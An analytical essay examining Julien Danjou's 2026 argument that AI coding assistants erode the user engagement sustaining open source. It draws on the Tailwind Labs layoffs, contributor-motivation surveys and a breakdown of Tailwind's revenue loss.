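# The "open source is getting used to death" argument after the Tailwind layoffs

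## The Tailwind layoffs and Danjou's essay

In February 2026, the French programmer Julien Danjou argued in *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death* that AI had broken an unwritten exchange that open source software depended on. Programmers gave their code away, and users gave back attention, bug reports, thanks and sometimes money. His opening example is Tailwind Labs, a small Canadian company that makes a very popular free tool for styling web pages. The company laid off three of its four engineers that January, and its founder blamed AI.

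Open source software has source code that anyone may use, change and pass on under a public licence. A maintainer keeps such a project working by fixing faults, reviewing other people's changes and releasing new versions. Many maintainers do this unpaid, in their spare time. Others work for a company that needs the project or sells something alongside it. Much open source code comes as libraries (also called packages), which are reusable code that other programs build on. A programmer who needs to read dates or compress files can download a library for the job from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, instead of writing the code.

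Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where outsiders can deal with maintainers in public. A user who finds a fault or wants a feature can file a public report or request, called an issue. A user who has already written the change can submit it as a pull request, which a maintainer then has to read and accept or reject. Both are forms of engagement, meaning anything users do that reaches the maintainer, from reading the documentation to paying. Usage, by contrast, is how much people run the code or build it into other software, and observers usually estimate it from download counts.

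A programmer who picks a library by hand normally has to read its documentation, so using a library used to involve at least a little engagement with it. Now an assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), such as Anthropic's Claude or GitHub's Copilot, can write the code that calls the library, so the programmer can use it without reading the documentation. A coding agent writes, runs and edits code by itself and also chooses the libraries, and the person instructing it may never learn which ones it chose.

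### The layoffs at Tailwind Labs

CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) is the language that controls how web pages look. Programmers traditionally write CSS rules in a separate file and attach them to parts of a page. Tailwind CSS supplies many small ready-made classes, which programmers name directly in the page's code. Each class does one thing. For example, `text-center` centres text, and `p-4` adds space around an element's contents. *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (Scott, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents to a 2025 survey of CSS users used Tailwind, more than used any other framework of its kind.

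The Tailwind framework is free to use. Tailwind Labs, which Adam Wathan runs, made money from sponsors and from selling website templates and components (menus, forms, page sections) for a one-time payment. It advertised these products on the framework's documentation site, and Wathan says customers had no other way to find out about them.

On 18 November 2025, a developer opened pull request number 2388 on that website's code, proposing an "llms.txt" endpoint, an address from which an AI model could fetch the documentation as plain text. The date comes from Gooding (2026), in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*; PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* gives 19 November. Wathan did not act on the request. In a podcast interview, Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, he explained that he was already worried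 about falling traffic and that the change would make it easier for people not to visit the site at all. He also thought the change would benefit users, and he described that conflict as the most frustrating part.

Over the Christmas break Wathan forecast the company's revenue properly for the first time in a while. Sales had slid so slowly that every month had felt like the bottom. The trend he plotted showed revenue dropping by roughly "15 grand a month", he said in another podcast interview, Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* At that rate the company would fail to make payroll in six or seven months. He had tried for two years to reverse the decline without success, so he decided to cut costs while he could still afford good severance pay. On 6 January 2026 he laid off three of the four engineers. That left three owners,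 one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*.

The next day Wathan answered a complaint about the neglected pull request and closed the request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced much of the comment on his blog. Wathan wrote that the engineers had lost their jobs because of "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". He said traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, figures that people have repeated ever since. He also said Tailwind itself was "growing faster than it ever has" and was bigger than ever.

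He refused the request because he thought that if LLMs could read the documentation more easily, fewer people would visit it and learn about the paid products, making the business even less sustainable. He also needed to spend his time making sure the remaining staff got paid rather than working on free features. According to PPC Land, he said he saw the idea's value and would like to find a way to add it.

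All of these numbers come from Wathan. In his comment, he said when traffic began to fall but not when revenue did; in both interviews he placed the peak in early 2023. He also gave no figure for usage in the comment, but in his own podcast that week, which Gooding quotes, he estimated that Tailwind was about three times as popular as when traffic to the documentation peaked. The 75% refers to engineers, and amounts to three people out of a staff of eight, including the owners. Danjou writes that Wathan laid off 75% of "the team", which makes the cut sound about twice as deep as it was, although Wathan used the same loose wording once in his comment. Wathan has since told Startups for the Rest of Us that AI was a big part of the cause but not necessarily all of it.

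The comment spread quickly, and the Hacker News discussion of the layoffs passed 1,100 points and 635 comments, by PPC Land's count. When users on GitHub pushed back, Wathan briefly made the repository private, and later acknowledged that he had overreacted because of the financial strain, The Decoder reported. Administrators locked the thread on 8 January. New sponsors soon followed. In September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify took over the whole team; the framework keeps its open source licence, but the company has closed its paid products to new customers, according to Wathan in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*.

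### What Danjou argues

Danjou's essay draws partly on his own career. On his website, he dates his start to 2002, when at 18 he became a developer of Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system. In 2007 he created awesome, a program that arranges windows on a Linux desktop, and from 2010 he contributed to the text editor GNU Emacs. In 2011 he joined a company working on OpenStack, a large open source project for running cloud services, and created Ceilometer, the part that measures how much of a cloud its customers use. OpenStack introduced him in a contributor profile as Ceilometer's technical leader. He later worked at Red Hat and Datadog, and in 2019 he co-founded Mergify, which sells tools that help engineering teams merge code and which he now runs.

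Danjou also still maintains open source code, including tenacity, his Python library for retrying failed operations. His follow-up essay, *Open Source After the Extraction*, reports that tenacity had 240 million downloads in one month and describes open source turning from a community into a supply chain.

He has been both a volunteer and a paid employee, and he now runs a company. His argument in the February essay has six steps.

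1. **An implicit deal sustained open source for 30 years.** Maintainers shared code, and users read the documentation, filed bugs, sponsored projects, sent patches and argued about design. Danjou calls this engagement the currency of the system. He accepts that the deal was fraying before AI, and cites Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* (2020) for the point that consumers already outnumbered contributors by thousands to one.
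2. **AI raises usage and removes engagement.** When Claude writes the Tailwind classes, nobody opens the documentation. When an agent builds a program from a dozen libraries, none of their maintainers sees a page visit, a GitHub star (the site's version of a "like") or a support request. Danjou insists that this is a change in the structure of open source, and not only a faster version of the old decline.
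3. **Lost engagement means lost money, feedback and recognition.** These were the returns that made it worth sharing code.
4. **Maintainers therefore stop.** Revenue drops, the maintainer burns out, and the library goes without care.
5. **Users generate their own code and do not share it.** People who still need what the library did ask an AI to write a substitute. They have no reason to publish the result.
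6. **The cycle runs in reverse.** For 30 years more users meant more rewards for the maintainer, a better library, and so more users again. Now each round leaves fewer maintainers, and the next programmer who looks at the economics sees no point in sharing. Nobody in the chain behaves badly or irrationally, in Danjou's telling, and the ecosystem consumes itself anyway.

He bases the economic part of this argument on *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a paper by Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann. In his summary, AI helps open source by making software cheaper to build but harms it by moving users away from direct contact with projects, and in the long run the harm outweighs the help.

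Lost income alone doesn't extend Danjou's argument from Tailwind to open source in general, because a volunteer who never sold anything loses no income when people stop reading the documentation. His case therefore relies heavily on recognition, and here he draws on his 20-odd years of experience. He says the paper leaves out people who write code because they want to, and notes that it acknowledges this gap. By his account, people started projects out of pride and kept maintaining them because users told them the work was good. "A lot of open source ran on ego", he writes, and he means it as a compliment. If a model reproduces a programmer's work without credit, the programmer loses that recognition. The only other maintainer he cites on this point is Michael Still, who maintained the pngtools library for 25 years and could name little that he got in return beyond an "occasional dopamine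 hit".

Danjou anticipates two objections. The first is that generating code is much easier than maintaining it. He gives the example of curl, a data-transfer tool that works because its developers have spent 20 years on edge cases, security fixes and the quirks of different systems, which nobody can generate in a weekend. He grants the point about curl but thinks the distinction is weaker than it looks, because AI also fixes bugs and handles edge cases, so software takes less work throughout its life. Five years ago, he says, no sensible programmer would have written a private date-parsing library or compression algorithm, and now it might be a weekend project. The second objection is that AI also contributes to open source, since agents send pull requests, write documentation and sort through issues. Danjou accepts that this helps with the mechanical work but does not think it replaces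 a person who cared enough to read the code and say that it mattered.

Parts of this argument are in some tension. In the Tailwind example, programmers and their agents use a library more than ever while its makers hear nothing from them. In the passage about weekend projects, programmers skip the library because a substitute is so easy to generate. Danjou mostly presents these as a sequence in which usage climbs, the maintainer gives up, and people then generate replacements. But if generating code is that easy, nobody needs to wait for the maintainer to give up, and downloads of the library should fall. The two effects could easily apply to different libraries, such as large and small ones, but the essay does not separate them.

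Danjou does separate what he sees from what he expects, at least in part. Under the heading of things happening now he puts three pieces of evidence:

- Tailwind's numbers, which he describes as a "Q4 report", though Wathan gave them in a GitHub comment.
- The decline of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Danjou says it lost 25% of its activity within six months of ChatGPT's launch, and concedes that it was shrinking already.
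- The experience of curl's maintainer, who reports that 20% of the security reports he receives are AI-generated garbage.

Danjou bets that users will increasingly move away from direct contact as AI improves. "I could be wrong", he writes, adding that the trend lines all point the same way.

Danjou gives no figures for how many maintainers have quit over lost engagement or how much generated code stays private. On the second point, he only asks, rhetorically, why anyone would share it. His argument that one company's bad year is part of a cycle depends on both claims, so a reader should probably treat them as part of the bet. His closing lines are more confident than his caveat, though, since he writes that "the question isn't whether this is happening" and moves on to what comes next.

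### Responses to the essay

Danjou's essay seems to have drawn little public discussion, certainly far less than the layoffs drew on Hacker News. One rough sign is its absence from daily.dev's *Best of Open Source February 2026* (2026), a list of 25 popular items from a news aggregator for programmers. The list includes a Hackaday article on how vibe coding (leaving the code to an AI) is killing open source, an InfoWorld piece on whether AI is killing it, and a post from the Jakarta EE project arguing that AI will not. A single aggregator's list is weak evidence about readership, but it shows that several writers made or disputed the same claim that month without referring to Danjou.

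One direct response came much later, on 27 November 2026, in *Free, Not Open* by the blogger randogoth (2026). The post cites Danjou for the Tailwind figures and describes the unwritten deal in nearly his terms, as publishing code in return for attention. Randogoth's own conclusion is that software by one author or one small company should stop being open source and become free to use, with its code kept private. Under the proposed licence, every release would automatically become open source if the author abandoned the program. The argument exempts projects like Linux, which the many parties who depend on them build together, and randogoth acknowledges that the writers cited in the notes stop well short of this remedy.

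Others debated the same claim without addressing Danjou, some of them before his essay appeared. On 11 January Willison (2026) quoted a programmer who, when asked about code that LLMs had absorbed, felt "great to be part of that" and saw it as continuing a lifelong effort to democratise knowledge. People argued about that post all day on Hacker News and on Lobsters, a similar site. In *Open Source in the age of AI*, John O'Nolan (2026), who works on the publishing system Ghost, found early 2026 a strange time to be a maintainer because AI had dramatically reduced the work of maintaining code while the foundations of open source projects looked shakier.

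The question was still open in the autumn. In the interview *「あと10年もたないかもしれない」Rubyの父 まつもとゆきひろが危惧するOSS文化の消滅* (2026), Yukihiro Matsumoto, who created the programming language Ruby, told the Japanese engineering magazine エンジニアtype that open source culture might not last another ten years. The magazine's summary links his worry to AI, which hides open source from its users, and to the growing load on developers. At the All Things Open conference, Jonathan Starr of the Open Source Endowment led a film screening and discussion titled "Is Open Source Dying?", according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026).

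The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) came closest to the idea underlying Danjou's essay in *Who Is Open Source About?*, though he was responding to Rich Hickey's well-known post "Open Source Is Not About You", which denies that users have any claim on maintainers. Lefkowitz replies that publishing code creates a long-term, implicit relationship between users and maintainers, and that programmers have barely begun to admit that this exchange exists, let alone spell out what each side owes.

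## The implicit deal between maintainers and users

According to Lefkowitz, maintainers who publish code gain a reputation that helps them find work or clients, influence over the tools other programmers use, knowledge from users' bug reports, and other people's help in keeping the code running. Danjou puts the exchange more briefly: "I share my code, you engage with it."

Danjou's version claims that users gave maintainers something and that maintainers kept going because of it. A loss of engagement is dangerous only if the second claim is true. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren et al., 2026) also assumes the second claim when it refers to "the engagement that sustains voluntary contribution". In its strict form, the implicit deal is an exchange that nobody needs to have agreed to. Maintainers publish code at no charge and keep it working, some users respond in ways that reach them,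 and the maintainers would do less without that response.

Users' responses can bring a maintainer four quite different returns:

- money, from sponsors or customers;
- feedback and help, such as bug reports, code, and questions that expose a confusing feature;
- a reputation that leads to jobs, clients or invitations to speak;
- the pleasure of being appreciated, which is worth something even to a maintainer who never looks for a job.

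A project can lose one of these and keep the others. Tailwind Labs lost most of its revenue while its framework became more popular. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, wrote in *Open Source is Not About You* that every release included many contributions from users, but that far fewer than 1% of users were customers of his company. He had used up retirement savings to create the language.

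Maintainers can also hear from users without getting any reward for it. *An Optimistic Outlook for the Future of Open-Source* (2026) quotes the creator of wiringPi, a library for the Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer. In a notice withdrawing the library, he said he had received over 10,000 emails from people whose code stopped working after an upgrade.

Even a salary doesn't guarantee that the work stays pleasant. *How much AI can a maintainer get away with using* (2026), a post on jvt.me, describes maintaining open source as part of a paid job and finding it "a little more a slog" as AI agents make more contributions possible. Willison, on the other hand, included fixes from 12 people, almost all AI-assisted, in one release of his tool for running language models, and found reviewing them less of a burden than he had expected. Danjou calls engagement a currency, but maintainers can't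 exchange one of these returns for another, and some engagement takes more work than it's worth to them.

### Gift culture, career signals and crowds

The idea that programmers give code away for recognition is about as old as the term "open source". In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that Linux developers worked for ego satisfaction and a reputation among other programmers. A year later, in *Homesteading the Noosphere*, he described them as living in a gift culture, where people gain status from what they give away rather than what they control. Raymond thought such cultures arise where nobody is short of necessities. Programmers had enough disk space, bandwidth and computing power, so they competed mainly for the respect of their peers. He also observed a strong taboo against removing someone's name from a project's credits. Danjou's complaint about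 models that reproduce code without credit fits this account well.

However, the respect in Raymond's account comes from other skilled programmers, who can read and judge the code. Many people who now use a library through an AI assistant would never have read its code anyway, so the author loses less of this respect than one might expect from the number of such users.

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole gave a more calculating explanation in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). A programmer who works on an open source project gives up time that could have gone elsewhere. Some of the benefit is immediate, such as fixing a fault that was getting in the way at work. The rest comes later, as better job offers or recognition from peers. Lerner and Tirole grouped these two later benefits as a signalling incentive, because both depend on other people seeing the work and inferring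 talent from it. The incentive is stronger when the work is more visible. Omidmand and Nosratabadi note in their summary of the theory, in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026), that the better job may come years later or not at all.

On this theory, the effect of AI agents on maintainers depends heavily on who stops seeing their work. When an agent installs a library, the person instructing it may never learn the author's name, but an employer who opens a job applicant's GitHub profile can still see the same code. AI-mediated use could therefore take away most of the thanks a maintainer gets while doing much less damage to their career.

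Danjou cites Nadia Eghbal's *Working in Public* (2020) for the ratio of consumers to contributors, but the book's argument is awkward for him. Eghbal compared many popular projects to stadiums, where one or a few maintainers perform for a large crowd. She argued that maintainers' attention is the scarce resource in these projects, and that users' questions and requests use it up. If she is right, an AI assistant that answers a beginner's question helps the maintainer by saving some of that attention.

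The ratio alone doesn't show whether engagement mattered. If one user in 2,000 contributes, a library with a million users has 500 contributors and could lose many of them and still have help. A library with 2,000 users has only one, and if that person switches to an agent, the maintainer hears from nobody.

### What contributors say about their motives

Since the early 2000s, researchers have asked open source contributors why they do the work. In a survey published in 2005, Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf asked 684 contributors for their top three reasons. Intellectual stimulation ranked first, followed by improving their skills and needing the software for work. Reputation ranked last of the ten reasons.

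Those ranks come from *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021), which repeated questions from that survey and two others of the same period. In June and July 2020, the researchers asked 242 contributors, most of them unpaid, whether they agreed with each of 21 possible reasons for contributing. Learning got 93% agreement, having fun averaged 91%, helping others 85%, career opportunities 67% and pay only 28%. Among the reasons included in both this survey and Lakhani and Wolf's, reputation had risen from tenth to fifth. It had also risen compared with a second early survey, but fallen from third to fifth compared with the other, which had only 81 respondents.

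Before showing respondents the list, Gerosa and colleagues also asked them open questions about why they had started contributing and why they continued. These answers are probably better evidence about the implicit deal, because respondents hadn't yet seen any suggested reasons. The table gives the share of respondents who mentioned each reason. The last column is a rough judgement about whether the reason depends on users responding to the contributor, and isn't from the survey.

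| Reason | To start | To continue | Depends on users responding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needing the software oneself | 29.0% | 21.7% | No |
| Learning | 20.7% | 22.6% | Partly, through feedback |
| Helping others | 18.0% | 26.7% | Users must exist but can stay silent |
| Returning a favour for other open source code | 12.9% | 18.0% | No |
| Belief in open source | 12.9% | 8.8% | No |
| Pay | 12.4% | 16.6% | Only if users are the ones paying |
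| Fun | 9.2% | 18.9% | No |
| Reputation | 4.1% | 10.6% | Yes |
| Career | 4.1% | 6.9% | Employers must notice |
| Belonging to a group | 3.2% | 8.8% | Fellow contributors must respond |

The table gives some support to Danjou's claim that praise from users keeps maintainers going, since more than twice as many people gave reputation as a reason for continuing as gave it for starting. But only about one in ten gave it as a reason for continuing, and most of the common reasons don't depend on hearing from users.

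I would not rely heavily on these percentages. The respondents were contributors of all kinds, and many may never have been responsible for a project. The sample was unlikely to include people who had quit because nobody thanked them. Almost half of the respondents came through a link on Twitter. People may also be more willing to say that they enjoy helping others than that they want praise, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi raise the same problem about surveys in this field.

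Motives also differ between groups. In the 2020 survey, newcomers' odds of naming career as a reason to continue were ten times those of contributors with at least 15 years' experience. The experienced contributors' odds of naming pay were more than five times the newcomers', as were their odds of naming the wish to help others. *What Motivates Whom?* (Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 208 software practitioners. Among those who had contributed to open source, people aged 18 to 24 were one of the groups that rated career advancement highest. If AI made open source work less visible to employers, it would hurt these people most, while a long-serving maintainer might hardly notice.

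These surveys record the reasons people give. Omidmand and Nosratabadi also looked at how much work people did. They combined 41 studies of open source and similar volunteer projects, and their main analysis covers 9,632 people. Enjoyment, belonging and the wish to help were no more strongly related to the amount of work than reputation, career and money were. Those first three motives predicted whether people intended to continue better than they predicted how much people contributed. The researchers suggest that a volunteer has to find the time outside work, whereas an employer sets hours aside.

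They also found that the desire for reputation is correlated with more work mainly on platforms that display people's standing, such as GitHub. This is probably the best evidence for Danjou's view in the motivation research. If people who want recognition work harder where others can see their standing, AI-mediated use that leaves no stars or followers could weaken their reason to work. But the finding is a correlation across platforms, and nobody in these studies removed the recognition to see whether people stopped working.

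### Whether there was ever a deal

Some maintainers reject the idea of a deal. "Open source is a licensing and delivery mechanism, period", Hickey wrote in a post that the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2018) recommended to his readers. He called open source a "no-strings-attached gift" and said users are entitled to the source code and the right to use and change it, but not to anything else, including his attention. He added that most Clojure users don't contribute and don't want to, and that he was fine with that.

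After several failures in widely used libraries, companies began to talk about their "software supply chain" and to draw up rules for how maintainers should test, release and secure their code. In *I am not a supplier*, Thomas Depierre (2022) replied that a supplier is someone you buy from, and that nobody had bought anything from him. He pointed to the clause in open source licences that provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and summed it up as "I owe you nothing". He said he would happily become a supplier for a fair price. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects, backed the distinction and proposed keeping the word "vendor" for a source that someone pays under a contract.

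The licences require almost as little of users. Under a permissive licence, users who pass the code on mostly just have to keep the copyright notice. Under a copyleft licence, anyone who distributes a modified version must also make its source code available. Neither kind requires users to report bugs, read the documentation or thank the maintainers. In *What comes after open source*, the programmer Steve Klabnik argues that licences can regulate how people distribute software but not, in practice, how they produce it.

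Klabnik nevertheless suspects that most developers believe in something like the deal. He thinks they would wrongly say that a company that improves permissively licensed code has to give something back. He goes further in *The culture war at the heart of open source*, arguing that the one-sided relationship with business that developers complain about is why people came up with the concept of open source.

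Much of this is compatible with Danjou's argument. Hickey and Depierre mainly deny that maintainers owe users anything. Danjou claims that users used to give something back, and a maintainer who owes users nothing can still lose heart when that stops. Depierre contradicts him once, by saying that volunteers put code online for people to use and "do not get anything from it". Depierre published this on 31 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, and was describing several years of frustration that AI can't have caused.

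A system can depend on a habit that nobody has agreed to keep. Most listeners to a donation-funded radio station never give, and the station survives on the few who respond to its appeals. If listeners switch to an app that plays the programmes without the appeals, the station may close even though nobody broke a promise. Danjou seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of "the deal nobody signed". The argument holds even if most users never engaged, because a small minority can be enough to sustain a project.

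Lefkowitz adds a reason to doubt that open source is ever purely a gift. He asks why Hickey would release the code to the public if he earned his money from consulting and could have enjoyed good colleagues and proud work anywhere. Lefkowitz thinks maintainers who publish code get something out of it, even if they rarely say what. The programmer brian d foy, in *Open source is not about money, or you*, also doubts Hickey's statement that his company was "in no way building Clojure for profit". Hickey himself warned that "morale erosion amongst creators is a real thing". He was complaining about demanding users, not silent ones, but he accepted that users' behavior affects whether maintainers want to continue.

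The radio station can count its donations, though, and Tailwind Labs has a comparable record because it sold products to people who visited its website. Nobody has shown how much response volunteers need from users or what they do when it stops.

Danjou's "30 years" is also approximate. Counting back from his essay gives 1996. *An open and shut case?*, by the blogger 0x4d44, dates the GCC compiler to 1987, Linux to the early 1990s and the founding of the Open Source Initiative to February 1998. So when Danjou wrote, programmers had been giving code away for more than 30 years, but the movement called open source was about 28 years old. GitHub launched in 2008 and became the dominant site for open source code around 2012, according to Gerosa and colleagues, so the GitHub profile that Danjou lists among the rewards was available for little more than half of those 30 years.

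The exchange changed in other ways too. Companies began to pay many of the people who write open source code, and fewer contributors now say they do it because they need the software themselves. In 2018, Hickey dismissed community-driven development as a "recently-invented mythology". "30 years" is a fair rough age for the custom of publishing code and hearing back from some of the people who use it, but it isn't evidence that one stable bargain lasted from 1996 until AI came along. Maintainers who have already lived through several versions of the exchange may find another.

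### Ego and the case of pngtools

Danjou's argument about ego covers several feelings, and one could fade without the others. He mentions pride in what one has built, hearing from users that it is good, being part of something bigger, and public standing from GitHub profiles and conference talks. He writes that this "was the fuel". He argues that when AI does the work, nobody files an issue to praise the design or writes a blog post about it.

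AI can damage maintainers' pride in their work even when users behave as before. A programmer with almost 30 years in open source wrote on jmmv.dev (2026) that working with coding agents was more productive but took away "the pride of craftsmanship", and with it the wish to release code publicly. He had lost interest in sharing because the work no longer felt like his own. Danjou's account of missing engagement doesn't cover this loss of motivation.

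Niklas Merz, a maintainer whose message the Open Source Initiative (2025) published, described periods of "tiresome work, low recognition and motivation" over many years, and said that small gestures helped to "relight the fire". His message supports Danjou's point about the value of thanks. It also suggests that thanks were scarce well before most people used coding agents.

A different kind of recognition may be emerging. In July 2026 Matthew Weier O'Phinney (2026), a long-time maintainer, noticed people posting images from a website that ranks individuals by their presence in AI models, and he posted his own. A good ranking might give maintainers some of the status they want, but it probably won't replace a message from someone whose problem their code has solved.

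One of Danjou's own examples counts, on its face, against the claim that maintainers give up without engagement. Michael Still has worked for 25 years on pngtools, a small set of command-line programs for inspecting and copying PNG images. Danjou calls Still's remark about the occasional dopamine hit an honest account of what happens when the feedback loop never closes. But more than 20 of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI didn't cause the lack of feedback, and Still carried on despite it.

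Danjou could reply that the occasional hit was enough to motivate Still, and that AI will take away even that. He may be right, which would mean that maintainers need very little from users but could quit if they lost it.

The upload record for Debian's *pngtools* package gives some idea of those 25 years. Debian's volunteers package other people's software for their version of Linux. They packaged version 0.4 in 2009 and were still using it in October 2021. That December a volunteer, Mathieu Malaterre, packaged a newer copy of the code, dated January 2012, which suggests that little or nothing had changed in almost ten years. Copies dated 18 December 2021, 11 January 2022 and 14 March 2022 followed. So new work on pngtools appeared about two weeks after an outsider took an interest in it. The record doesn't show who did the work or why, but the timing fits the idea that a little attention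 can prompt new work.

Debian also packaged versions 1.1 and 1.2 in February 2026, the month of Danjou's essay, and version 1.3 in October. A copy of the *pngtools* README, the project's introductory page, lists an automated test suite and a file of guidelines for AI agents working on the code. I'd guess that AI agents have helped with the revival, though the page doesn't establish it. If they have, AI reduced the work enough to make a thankless project worth continuing, which is roughly the opposite of what Danjou expects. This is only one small project, but it is the one he picked to show how lost recognition hurts maintainers.

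### Whether people will build anyway

The software company madewithlove, responding to the Tailwind layoffs rather than to Danjou, argued that programmers will keep building whether or not anyone pays them. It says that most photographers, rock bands and painters never earn anything from their work, and that most open source libraries come from one person working after hours. Tailwind may have lost three engineers but still has more than 330 contributors. On this view, a business model that was always shaky has broken down.

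The surveys give this reply a fair amount of support, since fun, learning and personal need all rank above pay. Ben Welsh, whom Willison quoted in 2025, made the selfish case for open source: "'Me' is probably the number one beneficiary of my open-source software work." He said it makes him more productive and less stressed. Nolan Lawson (2025), in *The fate of “small” open source*, accepted that language models had made some kinds of open source obsolete, but still saw people "pushing the boundaries". His example was Dominic Gannaway, who had built a new JavaScript framework, Ripple.js, even though sceptics saw no point in one because the models already knew React, an established rival, so well.

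The comparison with rock bands helps Danjou more than madewithlove seems to realise. A band that plays for free still hears applause, and Danjou thinks AI is taking applause away from programmers. A reply to him would need examples of bands that keep playing to empty rooms. Some do, and Still may be the programming equivalent, but people who work without an audience are a weaker basis for software that millions depend on.

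Maintaining a project is also different from building one. Ripple.js shows that people still start new projects, but starting is usually the fun part. Someone then has to answer security reports and keep the code working when other systems change. madewithlove's own second argument relies on this labour, because it praises the contributors to Expo, a framework for mobile apps, for dealing with changes in Android so that app developers don't have to. GitHub's count of 330 Tailwind contributors includes people who made a single small change years ago, so it is weak evidence of who does such work there. The finding that enjoyment predicts people's intentions better than it predicts the work they do is a reason for caution about promises to keep building for free.

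Ivar Grimstad (2026) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion from the users' side in *Will AI Kill Open Source?*, a February post on the Eclipse Foundation's blog that also doesn't name Danjou. He asks why programmers would stop reusing code that others have tested and proven, and thinks people will choose to have AI build on open source libraries instead of rewriting what they do. If he is right about demand, programmers will keep relying on shared libraries, and maintainers will have just as much work to do whether or not anyone thanks them.

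## What caused Tailwind's loss of revenue

Danjou attributes Tailwind Labs' loss of income to users no longer dealing with the company directly. Visits to its documentation and its revenue both fell. But AI could also have hurt the company by writing the menus and forms it sold, even if everyone had kept reading the documentation. Wathan also names causes other than AI. The more of the loss these other causes explain, the less Tailwind's figures support Danjou's argument about engagement.

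### How Tailwind Labs made money

The company sold its components and templates as a collection called Tailwind Plus, which also included Catalyst, a kit of matching buttons and form fields. A one-time payment of $299 bought lifetime access, including to anything the company added later. When Wathan renamed the product in 2025, he promised in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus* that none of this would change.

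A typical sale started with a programmer searching the web for how to do something in Tailwind and landing on the documentation, where the company advertised. This worked well for several years. First-day sales in February 2020 were $400,000, according to *Vercel is gonna buy Tailwind (probably)* (2026) in the newsletter Bytes. In April 2025 Wathan told The Panel, a podcast about running small software companies, that the website had about 10 million visitors a month and 20,000 people had bought the product. He also said the company did almost no deliberate marketing.

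Monthly revenue from a product like this is the number of visits, times the share that end in a sale, times the average price. Customers rarely had a reason to pay twice, so nearly all sales had to come from new customers.

### Lost visitors and lost buyers

A programmer who gets Tailwind code from an AI assistant may never visit Tailwind's website, and so never learn that Tailwind Plus exists. Another might know about it but ask the assistant to write a menu instead of buying one. Wathan described both effects to Tighten and said they "stack on top of each other". Danjou's argument is mainly about the missing visits.

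Wathan's figures give a rough idea of how much each effect could matter. In January 2026, documentation traffic was at about 60% of its early 2023 level and revenue was at about 20%, so revenue per visit had fallen to about a third. If each visit had kept earning as much as before, revenue would have fallen only to about 60%.

The share of the revenue loss attributed to lower traffic depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the drop in traffic first lowers revenue from 100 to 60, which is half of the 80-point loss. Applying the drop in revenue per visit first lowers revenue to 33, so traffic accounts only for the remaining fall to 20, a sixth of the loss. Comparing the logarithms of the two ratios avoids choosing an order and puts the traffic share at about 32%.

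This calculation assumes that the 80% fall in revenue, which Wathan didn't date, also began in early 2023. If revenue peaked earlier, some of the fall came before traffic started to drop, and lost traffic would explain more of the rest. But it could explain all of the rest only if revenue had already fallen to a third of its peak by early 2023, which seems very unlikely because Wathan says revenue peaked then. The 80% may also be too high. Rob Walling, who interviewed Wathan for Startups for the Rest of Us, recalled him saying that revenue was down perhaps 70%, and Wathan didn't correct him. In that case, revenue per visit fell by half, and lost traffic still doesn't explain a large part of the loss.

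The average also combines very different kinds of visits. Brian Casel, a host of The Panel, said he went to the site all the time to check the documentation. Quick lookups by regular users probably led to few sales and are the easiest visits for AI to replace, so losing them may have cost the company less than the average suggests. But someone new to Tailwind who lets an AI assistant write all of it may never visit the site, and newcomers were the people the company most needed to reach.

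Wathan ran something close to a test of this in spring 2025. He offered visitors a free email video course on building better interfaces, in which every example used something from the paid collection. He recommended the collection and offered a discount in the third email, then pitched it harder in the fifth. About 15,000 people signed up in three weeks, and he estimated that 13,000 of them weren't already customers. 25 people bought the collection, or about one for every 520 non-customers. He had hoped for seven to ten extra sales a day and got perhaps one.

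People who received those emails knew about the product, so a lack of discovery can't explain why so few of them bought it. The test is limited because Wathan had no similar course from 2022 to compare it with, some recent subscribers hadn't yet reached the final pitch, and Casel doubted that programmers buy this kind of product through email courses at all. But the result fits Wathan's statement in the same conversation that the share of visitors who bought was falling.

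The transcript of that conversation also includes the line "Traffic is increasing". It's attributed to Casel, who had just asked whether traffic was decreasing, but it reads like Wathan's answer. If Wathan did say it, the line is hard to reconcile with a 40% fall since early 2023. Perhaps most of the fall came later in 2025, or visits to other parts of the site made up for it. Either way, the company had been losing revenue for about two years by then, and its founder was worried about visitors who didn't buy.

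I think lost discovery was probably the smaller part of the problem. AI's total effect could still be larger, since AI may also be why visitors stopped buying.

### Market saturation and free competitors

On The Panel, nine months before the layoffs, Wathan gave four possible reasons for the falling sales: more free alternatives, AI, the one-time price, and a market that was filling up. He called all of this speculation. The list is useful because he gave it before his GitHub comment made the company a well-known example of what AI does to jobs.

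Market saturation fits the start of the decline well. In 2022 and early 2023, programmers were still discovering Tailwind and switching to it from other tools. By 2025, Wathan said, anyone who made websites knew what it was. A company that sells each customer one lifetime licence needs a steady supply of new customers, so its sales can fall even while the number of users is rising.

Adam Wathan said in January 2026 that Tailwind was growing faster than ever, but the market of people who choose their own components could still have been nearly full. Bytes reports that weekly installations had grown fivefold in two years, and credits language models with much of the increase. An AI tool that writes Tailwind code adds installations without adding a person who wants to buy ready-made components such as menus.

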